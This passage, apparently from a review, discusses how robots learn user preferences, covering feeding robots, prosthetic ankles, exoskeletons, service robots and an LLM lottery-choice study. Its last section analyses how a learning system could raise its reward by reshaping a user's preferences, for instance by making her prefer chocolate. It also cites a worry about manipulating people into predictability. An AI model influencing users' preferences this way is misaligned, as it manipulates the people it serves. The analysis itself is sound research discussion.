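Fifteen more people without impairments, aged 19 to 28, compared WAFFLE with a robot that fed them every 45 seconds and one that waited for them to turn to a camera and open their mouths. They took three bites with each method, both alone and in company, and ranked the methods without being told which was which. When they ate alone, 87% of them ranked WAFFLE first, and 67% did in company. The fixed interval was a weak baseline, since everyone eating alone thought the bites came too late. The open-mouth method did better, but only nine of the 15 thought its timing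 was right when they ate alone, compared with 13 for WAFFLE.

Padmanabha and colleagues then took the system to the homes of two people with impairments, a man with a spinal cord injury and a woman with multiple sclerosis. Each ate six bites alone and six in company, using a different robot arm. Both liked the system. The man said he felt in control of the meal, and the woman thought it did better than her carers, who sometimes offered food while she was still chewing.

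These two users did not try the competing methods, so all the evidence that WAFFLE is better than those methods comes from people who can feed themselves. On an assertiveness scale from 1 to 5, the man chose 1, the only setting he tried, and the woman chose 5 after trying 1, 3 and 5. All 15 people in the comparison had used 3.

Their enthusiasm raises a question about the earlier interviews, in which people judged automatic timing from videos, including one where the robot mistook a pause for the end of a sentence. A person who feels the arm stop whenever she chews may not feel that she has given up control. Alternatively, these two people may have been easier to please. A dozen bites each is too few to tell which explanation is right.

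### An empty spoon

In *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?*, Canal, Torras and Alenyà (2021) tested their robots only on able-bodied people. Thirty adults aged 20 to 39 chose how close a robot should come with a spoon, left empty for safety, how fast it should move and how much it should talk. Each person did the task twice and tried to tell in which run, if either, the robot had followed their choices. They did the same with a robot that put a shoe on them and one that helped them into a shirt. For these tasks, they could pretend to have an injured ankle or arm.

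They were right 67% of the time for feeding and 72% overall, compared with 33% for guessing at random among the three possible answers. They also found the tasks more pleasant when the robot followed their choices, although the difference was not significant for feeding alone. The wording may have encouraged agreement, since they were asked whether the interaction was more pleasant "when it was using the preferences".

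People can often notice whether a robot is following their instructions. Canal and colleagues also asked participants whether the robots would help dependent people, and whether using preferences would significantly improve that help. Most agreed. But the participants were young adults at a university, so their answers are evidence of what that group believes about dependent people, who might reasonably disagree.

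Neither Canal's study nor the 2020 study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues directly tested whether users always prefer full autonomy, although Karim and colleagues cite both as showing that users do not. Canal's study could not have shown this, because its robots were fully autonomous in every run.

### What stand-ins can and cannot establish

There are strong practical reasons to test on able-bodied people. Canal and colleagues thought their robots were not ready for the people who would eventually need them, and worried that testing in a care home would cause stress or false hopes. Testing with disabled participants may also require fitting a switch to their wheelchair, recalibrating the robot arm and having a carer there for the day. Illness can interrupt the work too. Nanavati and colleagues had planned their first in-home stay with a different community researcher, who died some months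 before it.

Stand-ins without impairments are also good at finding faults in a robot, because one that drops food or stops at the wrong moment will do so for many users. The 15 people who compared bite timings sometimes opened their mouths as the fork arrived, and the software responded to this movement by stopping the arm. Padmanabha and colleagues fixed this before anyone with an impairment used the system, by making the arm complete its movement once it was within five centimetres of the mouth.

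The preferences of people who need help eating are harder to infer from tests on students, because preferences depend on how much a choice burdens the person and what else she could do. Turning towards a camera is a small nuisance for a student, but some people cannot turn their heads at all. A student strapped into a wheelchair can eat normally an hour later, while someone who otherwise waits for a carer may gladly accept a robot that takes a minute per bite. One participant in the 2020 study said that the robot's limitations would not stop him from using it, since it "totally beats going hungry".

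Canal and colleagues argue that if able-bodied people reject a robot, dependent users probably will too, because they are less able to move out of its way. This is plausible when people reject the robot because they fear being hurt, but much less plausible when they reject it because it is slow or takes effort to use, since dependent users may lack the better alternative that able-bodied people have. Able-bodied people's approval isn't a safe guide either, because someone who can push the arm away may accept movements that would frighten someone who can't.

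All ten participants in the 2020 study had impairments, but ratings differed between those with greater and lesser limitations. If that difference is real, the gap between people with some impairment and people with none could be larger, and nobody has measured that gap for bite timing.

Data from stand-ins can still give a robot a first guess, provided that the guess is weak. The robot in the earlier example has to decide whether its user values distance or speed. If data from able-bodied people make it 95% sure that she values speed, she will have to choose the distant trajectory three times to bring the estimate down to about 50%. If it starts at 60%, one such choice brings it down to 36%. The difference in the number of questions matters for a person who tires easily.

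An adjustable setting such as τ helps in the same way, by letting the user override what the robot learned from others. But it changes only how readily the arm acts on a prediction. If the network makes wrong predictions from the head movements of someone with a tremor or a stiff neck, changing τ will not correct them. The network will need training data from people who move similarly.

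## Prosthetic ankles tuned by the wearer or by the clinician

Someone who wears an artificial leg can judge it from experience, unlike the students who tested feeding robots in place of people who cannot feed themselves. But a prosthetist, the clinician who fits artificial limbs, usually chooses the foot, and the wearer and the prosthetist may disagree about how stiff its ankle should be.

Most prosthetic feet work like springs. They bend and store energy as the wearer's weight moves forward over the foot, then return some of it as she pushes off. Stiffness is the turning force needed to bend the ankle by a given angle. An ankle that is too stiff jolts the leg when the heel lands, can push the knee too far back and returns less energy. An ankle that is too soft lets the foot slap the ground and gives too little support at the front, so the thigh muscles work harder to keep her stable. Over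 time, an abnormal gait can contribute to back pain and loss of bone density.

The wearer can feel whether the socket is comfortable, her muscles are tiring and she trusts her balance, while the prosthetist can see how she walks and compare her with many earlier patients. But in practice, both have little information for choosing a foot. *The Footropter* (Bartlett, Moores and colleagues, 2025) reports that manufacturers do not publish the stiffness of their prosthetic feet. Prosthetists read a stiffness category off a chart based on the patient's weight and a rough activity level. The patient typically tries one foot and then wears it for years.

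### Silent votes on 13 stiffness levels

Shepherd and Rouse (2020), in *Comparing preference of ankle–foot stiffness in below-knee amputees and prosthetists*, recruited seven highly active people with a below-knee amputation and seven prosthetists from one rehabilitation hospital to compare the two groups' preferences. The wearers used an experimental foot with a small motor that changes its stiffness between walks. The motor moved in several short bursts, so nobody could tell from the sound how far or in which direction the stiffness had changed.

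Each wearer practised for about half an hour and named a preferred stiffness. The researchers then tested 13 levels, from 66% to 150% of that stiffness in steps of about 7%, three times each in random order. In each of the 39 trials, the wearer walked ten metres and back, which took about 15 seconds, then pointed to an arrow to ask for more or less stiffness, with no option to ask for no change. Several prosthetists watched from the side and drew their own arrows without talking to each other or seeing the wearer's answer.

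A wearer's or prosthetist's ideal is the stiffness at which they are equally likely to ask for more or less. The prosthetists' ideals were 26% stiffer than the wearers' on average (p < .001). The gap was 40 to 50% for two of the wearers, while two others roughly agreed with their prosthetists.

Shepherd and Rouse suggest several reasons for the gap. The effects of a soft ankle, such as a slapping foot, may be easier to see than those of a stiff one, and the prosthetists wrote more comments about them. Prosthetists may also consider a soft ankle more harmful. The wearers may also have wanted a softer ankle to cushion this particular foot's impact, which they could feel but the prosthetists could not see.

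The wearers were also much more consistent. The coefficient of variation measures how much a judge's answers scatter around her ideal, as a percentage of that ideal. It averaged 5.6% for the wearers and 23% for the prosthetists (p = .014). Assuming that the scatter follows a bell curve, it gives the probability that a judge will ask for less stiffness:

P(less) = Φ(percentage above her own ideal / coefficient of variation)

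Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. When the ankle is 10% stiffer than a typical wearer's ideal, x is 10 / 5.6, or about 1.79, and she asks for less stiffness about 96% of the time. When it is 10% stiffer than a prosthetist's ideal, x is 10 / 23, or about 0.43, and the prosthetist asks for less about 67% of the time. The ankle would have to be 41% stiffer than the prosthetist's ideal to reach 96%. Neighbouring stiffness categories of one common prosthetic foot differ by about 11%, so a typical wearer would notice a foot one category too stiff, but a prosthetist watching her would often miss it.

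The comparison was not entirely fair to the prosthetists. The wearers had more practice and did 14 to 23 extra trials near their ideal setting to measure their consistency. Several prosthetists also thought that some wearers hid the changes by using their knees differently. However, the researchers had to exclude one wearer's score because the answers were too consistent to measure, and one prosthetist's answers about one wearer because they ran in the wrong direction. Both exclusions probably made the difference in consistency look smaller.

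### Deciding together

Each wearer then worked with one prosthetist to agree on a stiffness, as they would in a clinic. The prosthetist passed their requests to the researcher. Most pairs repeated the task four times, from different starting levels. In five of the six pairs with complete data, the agreed stiffness was between the wearer's ideal and the prosthetist's. On average it was not significantly closer to either one (p = .67), but a test on six pairs could detect only a very lopsided pattern.

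One wearer gave very consistent answers when alone and was one of the two who disagreed most with the prosthetists. In conversation, this wearer moved a long way towards the prosthetist's choice. The wearer later said this was because they trusted the expert's judgment, and added that the prosthetist might know which stiffness would be better for them over the years. In another pair, the prosthetist mostly let the wearer decide because the changes were too small to see.

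A robot that learned only from the agreed stiffness would record the stiffer ankle as the trusting wearer's own preference. That record would misrepresent how the ankle felt to her, but it might match what she wanted on reflection, since a person can like a softer ankle and still care more about her health in ten years. The robot should store both the silent answers and the agreed stiffness, because they are evidence about different things. The same applies when a carer influences an older person's answers.

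The prosthetists' comments suggest that a prosthetist could rule out stiffness levels that look harmful and let the wearer choose among the rest. Prosthetists often wrote that a walk looked good even when the stiffness was some way from their ideal, and the levels that drew these comments had a standard deviation of 18%. On average, the prosthetist's ideal was 26% above the wearer's, which puts the wearer's about 21% below the prosthetist's, only slightly more than one standard deviation. This approach would not settle the cases where they disagree by 40 or 50%.

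### Is the more consistent judge right?

The wearer's greater consistency is not enough reason to let her decide, because answers can be consistent and still wrong, like the readings of a bathroom scale that are always three kilograms too low. In the choice model, a judge with a low coefficient of variation resembles a person with a high β. Neither number measures whether the reward behind the wearer's choices includes everything that is good for her.

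Software could easily make this mistake by weighting each person's answers by the inverse of their variance, a standard way to combine noisy measurements. Suppose the wearer's ideal is 100 and the prosthetist's is 126, and each has the average scatter for their group. If both give the same number of answers, the wearer gets about 96% of the weight and the combined estimate is 101. This is sensible if both are trying to measure the same thing. But if the wearer is judging her comfort today and the prosthetist is judging the risk to her knees, their answers measure different things. Someone then has to decide how much each aim matters, because the scatter in the answers doesn't show that.

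Consistency also depends on how well a judge can sense differences in stiffness. Shepherd, Azocar and colleagues (2018), in *Amputee perception of prosthetic ankle stiffness during locomotion*, found that when stiffness changed by 7.7%, eight wearers could tell an increase from a decrease 75% of the time. Those who noticed smaller changes also chose their preferred stiffness more consistently. A 7.7% change altered the ankle's maximum forward bend by only 0.77 degrees, which may explain why observers struggle to see it. The method of choosing also affects consistency. When these wearers used a dial on a treadmill, their coefficient of variation averaged 14.2%, compared with 5.6% in the later experiment with arrows.

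A consistent answer also doesn't have to reflect a strong preference. A wearer may reliably ask for slightly less stiffness and still be quite happy with the ankle as it is. Shepherd and Rouse did not measure how satisfied wearers were at stiffness settings other than their preferred one, so it is unknown how much wearers would mind being overruled.

The most serious objection is that a 15-second trial is too short. People take weeks to adapt their gait to a new foot, and over several years it may damage a knee before the wearer feels anything wrong. But the prosthetists had no measurements of long-term damage either, and the experiment did not test whether their choices prevent it. Deferring to them for the sake of the wearer's health would require evidence that their judgment predicts health better than the wearer's comfort does. One way to get that evidence is to send some wearers home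 with their own choice and others with their prosthetist's, then examine their joints years later. Even that would not settle the philosophical question of how far a person's good depends on what she wants.

### Symmetry, speed and energy

In the meantime, researchers can check whether the preferred stiffness is associated with any measurable feature of walking. In *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness*, Clites, Shepherd and colleagues (2021) gave seven wearers an unmarked dial and asked them to find their preferred stiffness while walking on a treadmill at three speeds. On another day, the wearers walked at each speed with the ankle at that stiffness, and at 15% and 30% above and below it, while the researchers measured their metabolic rate (how fast the body uses energy) and 25 features of their gait.

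Of the 25 features, only symmetry was best near the preferred stiffness. Symmetry was measured by how closely the prosthetic ankle's angles matched the other ankle's while each foot was on the ground. It peaked at about 7% below the preferred stiffness, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% below to 4% above. The result remained significant after a correction for testing 25 features, though Clites and colleagues call this part of the work exploratory.

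This gives some support to the wearers' choices, because asymmetric walking is linked to osteoarthritis of the knee. An ankle 26% stiffer than the wearer's ideal, like the average prosthetist's choice in the earlier experiment, would be well outside the interval. Walking speed only partly supports the wearers' choices, because people chose to walk more slowly when the ankle was softer than they preferred, but not when it was stiffer.

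Stiffness made no measurable difference to metabolic rate anywhere in the range tested, so wearers had no energy-saving level to find. The lack of a link between preferred stiffness and metabolic rate therefore does not show that they ignore effort. Body weight also did not predict preferred stiffness, although manufacturers' charts use it to recommend a foot. Seven people are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but the result is a reason to let patients try more than the recommended foot.

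The right setting also depends on walking speed and slope. Six of the seven wearers preferred a softer ankle at their comfortable speed than at slower or faster speeds. In *Patient-Preferred Prosthetic Ankle-Foot Alignment for Ramps and Level-Ground Walking*, seven wearers chose the angle of the ankle instead of its stiffness. They wanted the toes about 8 degrees higher when walking up a 10-degree ramp than on level ground, and about 5 degrees lower when walking down. A conventional foot can only be set to a compromise between these angles, but a robotic ankle could change its angle with the slope.

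None of the prostheses in these four experiments learned anything. The researchers measured people's preferences, and either the wearer or a researcher changed the setting.

### Exoskeletons that the user tunes

Exoskeletons raise a similar question about who should choose the settings. University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022) explains that experts usually choose them, often by searching for those that minimise the energy the user expends. Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022), in *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, instead let 24 people without disabilities tune a pair of powered ankle exoskeletons themselves. They did this on a touch screen with a blank grid, where moving in one direction changed the strength of the push and moving in the other changed its timing. The users did not know this and had to go by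 feel.

Participants settled on a setting in 105 seconds on average. Preferred push strength ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres between people, but one person's repeated choices had an average standard deviation of 1.7 newton-metres. The half of participants who were new to exoskeletons wanted a stronger push as the experiment went on. The other half, who knew the technology, preferred a stronger push than the newcomers. A preference can therefore be repeatable within a session and still change with experience. If the same is true of prosthetic feet, a single fitting is a poor basis for choosing a foot that the patient will wear for years.

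In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 11 healthy people use a thumbstick to tune four timings of a hip exoskeleton, which took 10.9 minutes on average. Their preferred timings differed by up to 22.5% of a stride. They used 16.6% less energy with their chosen settings than when they wore the exoskeleton with its assistance off.

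The assistance saved energy, but letting participants choose its timing may not have added to that saving. When the researchers moved each timing by up to 8% of a stride in either direction, energy use did not change significantly, so a standard setting might have saved as much for many of the participants. They may have been choosing for comfort, which the energy measurements would not capture.

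Users set these two exoskeletons directly, as they would adjust a car seat, so these devices did not learn preferences either. Setting them directly avoids errors of inference but becomes slow when many settings affect each other.

### Devices that learn the setting

Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, used preference-based learning on Atalante, an exoskeleton that moves the legs of people with impaired mobility. The user tries one gait after another and says whether she liked each more or less than the last. She can also suggest a change, such as a longer step, which the software records as a preference for the changed gait over the current one. To choose the next gait, the software samples a reward function that plausibly fits her feedback so far and picks the gait that scores highest on it. It therefore spends most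 of its trials on promising gaits, and its estimates of the bad ones stay inaccurate. In a test with three people, it settled on a slightly different step length for each.

Each added setting multiplies the number of possible gaits, so six settings with ten values each would give a million combinations. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) made the search manageable by working along one line at a time. Each line runs in a random direction through the best gait found so far, and the search is limited to gaits on that line and gaits that already have feedback. They used this method to tune six settings, including step length, step width and pelvis tilt, for six able-bodied people.

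Metabolic rate would have been the wrong target for Atalante, because the exoskeleton does the work of walking. An analysis of the gaits the software had identified showed that most users' preferences fitted a measure of stability in motion, while one user's fitted measures of stability at rest. Designing every gait for stability in motion would have served that user badly. But people who can walk unaided may want something different from an exoskeleton than people who cannot. The same problem arose when students tested feeding robots.

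Some devices also learn from earlier users. *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023) presents a method for tuning four settings. According to the University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station*, a neural network trained on earlier users' preferences ranks possible settings for a new user, who compares the suggestions with her previous choice. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) instead presents a method that learns only from the current wearer, to avoid having to collect data from many people.

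Bartlett and colleagues applied this kind of learning to a prosthetic foot. The Footropter has no motor, so a prosthetist adjusts the front and the heel separately with hand tools, following suggestions from software that Tucker's group released. Two wearers walked with one combination of settings after another and said which they preferred. After 24 comparisons for one wearer and 22 for the other, the software's best guess had stayed the same over the last few.

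A stable estimate of a wearer's preference may still be wrong. One wearer ended at the softest heel the foot allowed and the other at the softest front, so both might have chosen a softer setting if one had been available. Each change took about a minute, and the wearers sometimes forgot how the previous setting had felt. Bartlett and colleagues, some of whom hold a patent on the device, acknowledge that repeatable preferences are not necessarily good for wearers in the long term.

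Learning separately for every walking speed would take even more comparisons. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, reduce the number by assuming that a person has similar preferences at similar speeds, so an answer at one speed also gives some evidence about nearby speeds. They tested this on recorded answers from nine healthy adults, using five trials per condition. For an ankle exoskeleton at different walking speeds, the correlation between the software's estimates and reference estimates based on all of a person's data rose from 0.644 to 0.720. For an elbow exoskeleton under varying load and fatigue, it rose from 0.476 to 0.526. Learning each condition separately would have taken about eight trials per condition for the ankle and six for the elbow to match these results.

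The software learned from these recordings afterwards, so nobody has yet worn an exoskeleton tuned this way. In simulations, sharing answers made the estimates worse when preferences changed abruptly between conditions. The prosthesis wearers who liked a softer ankle at their comfortable speed illustrate a related risk. Software with data only from slow and fast walking would probably have predicted a stiffer ankle for the comfortable speed in between, which they would use most.

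A simple check is to let the person compare the learned setting with others. In *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, software tuned a robotic prosthesis for one wearer's comfort, using the wearer's judgments of whether each setting was better or worse than the last. The software raised the stiffness from 800 to 1,041 newton-metres per radian and changed the timing of the push. The wearer then compared the result with a generic setting and the software's starting setting, switching between them in any order, and ranked the starting setting first.

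## Service and companion robots before and after people meet them

The wearers in the previous section judged a prosthesis after walking on it, but people often have to say what they want from a service robot, such as one that sells food or makes deliveries, before they have met one. Designers can rely on those answers only if people still want the same things after meeting the robot.

### Answers before and after contact

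Vlachos, Jochum and Demers (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Different Social Robots on Attitudes toward Preferences*, surveyed visitors at an art exhibition before and after they met two robots. One robot looked like a machine and interacted through touch, while the other looked human and interacted by talking. Beforehand, visitors said they preferred soft materials, but afterwards they preferred touching the machine-like robot, which was hard. They had also wanted to start any touching themselves, but later preferred contact that went both ways. At first they favoured communicating with a robot that could see, and later with one that could touch.

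Vlachos and colleagues questioned the same visitors twice, but the two questionnaires may not have measured the same thing. A question about materials covers one feature, while the two robots the visitors met also differed in looks and movement. Suppose softness adds 1 point to how much a visitor wants to touch a robot, and a human appearance takes away 2 because she feels awkward touching something that looks like a stranger. If the human-like robot was also the softer one, she will prefer to touch the hard robot by 1 point while still liking soft materials better. Her first answer was then accurate, but it didn't cover human appearance, which decided her choice. Vlachos and colleagues similarly suggest that social conditioning can make people reluctant to touch a robot that looks very human.

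Contact may also have changed what visitors wanted, or given them a preference where before they had only guessed. A second group that answered both questionnaires without meeting the robots would help separate these explanations. Visitors also chose whether to take part, so people who dislike touching strange machines may have stayed away.

Wzietek, Siebert and Roesler (2024), in *Imagination vs. Reality*, studied a café in a Swedish city centre where customers order ice cream through an app and a robot serves it from behind glass. They compared people on the campus of a technical university, who had never heard of the café and only imagined going there, with customers who had just bought ice cream from the robot.

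| | Imagined the café | Bought ice cream there |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 63 | 65 |
| Average age | 25 | 37 |
| Would prefer a human server | 45 | 29 |
| Would prefer a robot server | 18 | 36 |
| Average acceptance of the robot for this job (0 to 100) | 83 | 94 |

The people who imagined the scene clearly preferred a human. The customers had no clear preference, since a split of 36 to 29 could easily arise by chance. But the customers were also older than the students and more excited about robots, and they had chosen to visit a robot café, so the difference may not be due to being served by the robot. If people who prefer robot service are about three times as likely to go there, the customers would have answered as they did even if the visit changed nobody's mind. The researchers also questioned them right outside the café, where some may have felt they should be kind about the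 robot. Wzietek and colleagues call the comparison exploratory and recommend giving the same people the questionnaire before and after they are served.

The two groups agreed on what the robot should look like. Shown pictures of three robots, 46 people in each group chose an industrial arm over two more humanlike machines. The researchers had expected the people imagining the scene to prefer a humanlike robot, because a human usually does this job. The customers may have picked the arm because it resembled the robot that had just served them, but the people on campus had no such reason. The pictures showed what the robots looked like, so people probably needed less imagination to answer this question than to say how it feels to be served by a machine.

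### Ratings, choices and continued use

The ice-cream study also shows that people can rate a robot highly and still prefer a human. Of the 65 customers, 54 gave the robot full marks for acceptance and 29 would rather have had a human server, so at least 18 must have been in both groups.

People's ratings can even conflict with their choices. Hriscu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Robots Intervene?*, had 32 people play a nurse who collects food, drinks and pills for a patient in a simulated hospital storeroom. Everyone did the task twice, once with each of two versions of a robot assistant, in random order. The insistent version followed them around, offered help when they moved or turned, and asked them to look at it when they spoke. The reserved version kept its distance unless they needed it, and offered help mainly when they turned towards it or reached a table where they might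 get stuck.

Participants rated the insistent robot clearly more intrusive than the reserved one (2.88 versus 1.91 out of 5). The researchers had expected them to prefer the reserved robot, but 14 preferred the insistent robot, 15 the reserved robot and 3 neither. Those who chose the insistent robot agreed that it intruded more, but said it was better company in an unfamiliar place. Those who chose the reserved robot liked the autonomy and felt less pressure. A designer who had only the intrusiveness ratings would have given everyone the reserved robot, including the 14 who preferred the insistent one.

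Only 29 people expressed a preference, so the share of all users who favour the reserved version could be anywhere from about a third to 70%. None of the participants worked in a hospital, and a nurse who knows the storeroom might have less use for a companion. But the same people tried both robots, so differences between groups cannot explain why the ratings didn't match the choices.

To find out whether people keep using a robot, researchers have to leave it with them. In *Personalization in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Lee, Forlizzi and colleagues (2012) report a four-month field experiment with Snackbot, a wheeled robot that delivered fruit, chocolate and cookies to offices at Carnegie Mellon University. Each of the 21 participants used it for about two months. It made small talk with all of them, with a hidden operator picking each line from scripts. After the first few visits, its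 remarks to nine participants also drew on its records. It might mention their favourite snack, say it had missed them when they were out, or apologise for the number of times it had broken down in front of them.

These nine people became friendlier towards the robot. They volunteered personal information more than twice as often as the other 12, and they were more willing to do it favours, such as suggesting stops for a building tour. This may be partly because the personalised version talked more, taking one or two extra turns per visit. But personalisation made no significant difference to how satisfied people were with the service (6.05 out of 7 with it, 6.22 without) or how willing they were to continue. Everyone got free snacks, which may have kept satisfaction high in both groups.

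The data on actual use were less favourable than the ratings. Of the 32 people who signed up, eight never ordered anything. Two more, both assigned to the personalised robot, left after two deliveries because the schedule did not suit them. The satisfaction scores come from the people who stayed. Later in the experiment, participants with the personalised robot met it 5.7 times on average and the others met theirs 4.3 times, but with so few people the difference was not significant.

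Ratings and behaviour also differed in an experiment with Nao, a small humanoid robot that exercised alongside 40 people, mostly university students. For half of them, the robot chose the exercises. It did two with them, asked which they preferred, and used the answers to choose the next pair. The other half named the kind of exercise they wanted each time. People whose robot chose the exercises rated it as more competent (6.6 out of 9, compared with 5.4) and had more trust in their working relationship with it. The feeding-robot users may have been more wary of giving up control because a fork arriving at the wrong moment is a much bigger worry than a badly chosen stretch.

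The exercise study measured behaviour in two ways. After 14 exercises, the robot offered two more, and all but one person in each group accepted. At the end, people could leave an email address if they wanted to train with the robot again without pay. More people did so after the robot had chosen for them, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = .06). Leaving an email address shows more commitment than giving a rating, but much less than exercising with a robot every week.

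For *Robots in the Wild*, researchers gave Roomba vacuum cleaners to 30 households and followed their use for six months, making 149 home visits. They needed special methods to learn about routines that the householders had stopped noticing. This is a problem for questionnaires about continued use, because people may become less able to describe how they use a robot as it becomes part of their day.

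### Setting statements against behaviour

Most of these comparisons rely on stated preferences, even after people had experience with the robots, and do not compare them with revealed preferences. The exhibition visitors stated their preferences before and after contact, and the storeroom participants said which robot they preferred without having to go on working with it. In the ice-cream study, the customers answered the same question as the people who imagined the scene.

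The customers had also bought ice cream from the robot, but the café had no human server to choose instead. Their purchases therefore don't reveal a preference for robot service that conflicts with what 29 of them then said. They show only that the customers preferred going there to whatever else they might have done, perhaps because they were curious or wanted ice cream. Signing up for Snackbot and never ordering is a clearer conflict between what people say and what they do, although signing up was free and some people may just have forgotten.

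The exercise robot provides a more direct comparison for the 20 people whose exercises it chose. Its software ranked five kinds of exercise from seven of each person's choices, and each person also ranked them. The two rankings had the same favourite for 65% of the people, compared with 20% for a random guess. The mismatches had different causes. One person's favourite came up only once in the session, the operator made mistakes typing in another's spoken answers, and a third person's choices were inconsistent with the ranking they gave afterwards.

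The researchers treated the stated ranking as the truth, so they counted the third case as an error in the person's input. But the person may have enjoyed an exercise that did not fit their idea of what they like, then given a ranking based on that idea. Seven choices are too few to decide between these explanations, and a robot that always relies on the choices, or always on the ranking, will sometimes be wrong.

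The choices in the other group would have been even harder to interpret. Of the 17 people who explained how they had picked their exercises, ten said they tried everything once to see what the robot could do, and seven went by preference. Software that treated all these choices as preferences would have rated the ten curious people as liking everything about equally. Most people who had to compare two exercises they had just done said they judged by enjoyment. The wording and timing of a choice therefore affect what it reveals, and choices made during someone's first hour with a robot may mainly reflect curiosity.

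Snackbot also used its records to tell one participant that it had noticed they always ordered Reese's Cups and must really like them. The participant was embarrassed that the robot had pointed out a junk-food habit. The record was accurate, and the participant may well have liked the chocolates, but a record of choices does not show which ones a person wants a robot to encourage. People can order chocolate every day and wish they did not, or not want the whole corridor to hear about it.

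### Showing a machine or telling it

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, directly compared choices with written instructions. In their experiment, an AI system rather than a robot made bets on behalf of 267 adults in the United States. Each person first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a sure payment or a larger but risky one. They then wrote instructions for the AI and made 13 more choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the AI. Real money depended on how well the AI chose, so people had a reason to write good instructions.

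The AI, Anthropic's large language model Claude Opus 4.5, correctly predicted 74% of a person's later choices from her earlier ones, 71% from her written instructions, and 65% with no information about her. The difference between using earlier choices and using instructions is statistically reliable but small, less than half a question out of 13. Answers to as few as two well-chosen questions were enough to match the accuracy of predictions from written instructions, which suggests that a robot may not need to ask for many comparisons.

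The problem seems to be how people write their instructions. When Ellis and Huang had the same model read a person's first 13 choices and write the instructions itself, the predictions were correct 73% of the time, about as often as with the choices themselves. The model's instructions were more than six times as long as the human ones, which averaged 239 characters. So written instructions can contain the information needed for these predictions, but most people left it out of theirs.

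Choices had a larger advantage over written instructions for people whose attitudes to risk are harder to describe. Suppose someone prefers a sure payment to an 80% chance of a larger one. If both chances are cut to a quarter of what they were, she must choose between a 25% chance of the smaller payment and a 20% chance of the larger one. Under the standard economic theory of risk, she should still prefer the smaller payment, but many people switch. Their choices reveal this reversal, which few people would think to write down. Choices and instructions worked about equally well for participants who showed no such reversals, but the advantage of choices was about six percentage points larger for those who showed all four reversals the experiment could detect.

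Participants also had to pick which source the AI should use in one of the rounds that could determine their bonus. Among those for whom one source was better, 56% picked it, not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Most had picked a source they believed was at least as good as the other, but their beliefs were often wrong. These participants resemble the passengers who failed to recognise their own driving. Letting users decide how to teach a robot respects their wishes but may not give them the more accurate robot.

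Ellis and Huang's scoring favoured choices over instructions, because it measured how well each predicted the person's later choices between similar lotteries. If someone wrote "avoid risk" because she thought she gambled too much, and then gambled again, the AI that followed her instruction scored lower. The researchers acknowledge that a person's true preference may be unclear when short-term temptation or a wish to look good makes her statements and choices differ. The average across people also doesn't show that instructions worked better than choices for 28% of them.

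The difference could be larger or smaller for a robot. A lottery's prizes and chances are all on the screen, while a person choosing between two ways of being touched or fed may overlook something important. A spoken instruction could then add a feature that her choices would not reveal, as with the coffee cup and the laptop. A robot could use both sources, but its designers would have to decide what it does when the two sources conflict. Ellis and Huang gave two models both kinds of information. When the two sources led to different predictions, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. A buyer who compared only the models' average accuracy would not notice this difference.

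### How a robot could change what someone wants

So far, the problem has been to find out what a person wants. But a robot that lives or works with someone may also change it. Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, set out the argument in four steps:

1. A robot learns a person's preferences and adapts its behaviour to them.
2. The adapted robot changes what the person does.
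3. What people do can create new preferences as well as express old ones.
4. The robot will therefore change the preferences it is trying to learn.

They think the risk is greater for robots than for software on a screen because people respond to a robot's physical presence. They cite experiments in which people followed instructions from a robot more readily than from a tablet, and changed their answers to match those of a group of robots. They also worry that a learning system could manipulate people into becoming more predictable, since predictable people are easier to serve.

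The third step is the weak one. Franklin and Ashton first say that behaviour can lead to new preferences, then conclude that any change in behaviour caused by a robot does so, which does not follow. Someone may do a neck stretch because Snackbot asks her to, and still like neck stretches no more than before. The obedience and conformity experiments they cite measured what people did or said, which is not enough to show that their preferences changed. The weaker claim that behaviour can lead to new preferences is still plausible, because most people can think of a food or a kind of music they came to like through repetition.

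Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this possibility into mathematics. The usual models of a learning machine give the person one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let it change over time, partly in response to what the machine does:

total reward = R₁(what the robot does on day 1) + R₂(what it does on day 2) + …

R₁ is the person's reward function on day 1, and R₂ is her reward function on day 2, which may depend on what the robot did on day 1. Under this formula, the robot can get a high total either by doing what she wants or by changing what she wants into something easier to provide.

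Suppose a snack robot decides what to bring a user for ten days. At first, fruit is worth 5 points to her and chocolate 3. If she gets chocolate three days in a row, she acquires a taste for it, and from the fourth day it is worth 8. The two simplest plans then compare like this:

| Preferences used to judge the ten days | Fruit every day | Chocolate every day |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has on each day | 50 | 65 |
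| Those she had on day 1 | 50 | 30 |
| Those she has at the end | 50 | 80 |

If the software adds up her satisfaction as it goes along, the robot will bring chocolate because doing so scores higher. This requires no intention to manipulate her, just as the simulated hand needed no intention to deceive. By the end she will sincerely say that she likes chocolate, and her choices will confirm that the robot has learned her preferences correctly.

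One partial remedy is to make the software plan only a short way ahead. If it considers one day at a time, it brings fruit, because 5 is more than 3. It would have to plan at least six days ahead to choose chocolate. But a robot that plans only a short way ahead can still change people by accident, for example by bringing chocolate a few times to find out whether they like it. It will also be poor at tasks that need longer planning.

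Another option is to judge everything by the preferences she started with. This protects the fruit-eater, but it would also stop an exercise robot from helping someone enjoy a sport she disliked at first, even if she had asked for that help. Judging by the preferences she ends up with rewards the robot for making her easy to please. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what such a system should aim for, and find that each either allows influence people would not want or is too cautious to be much use.

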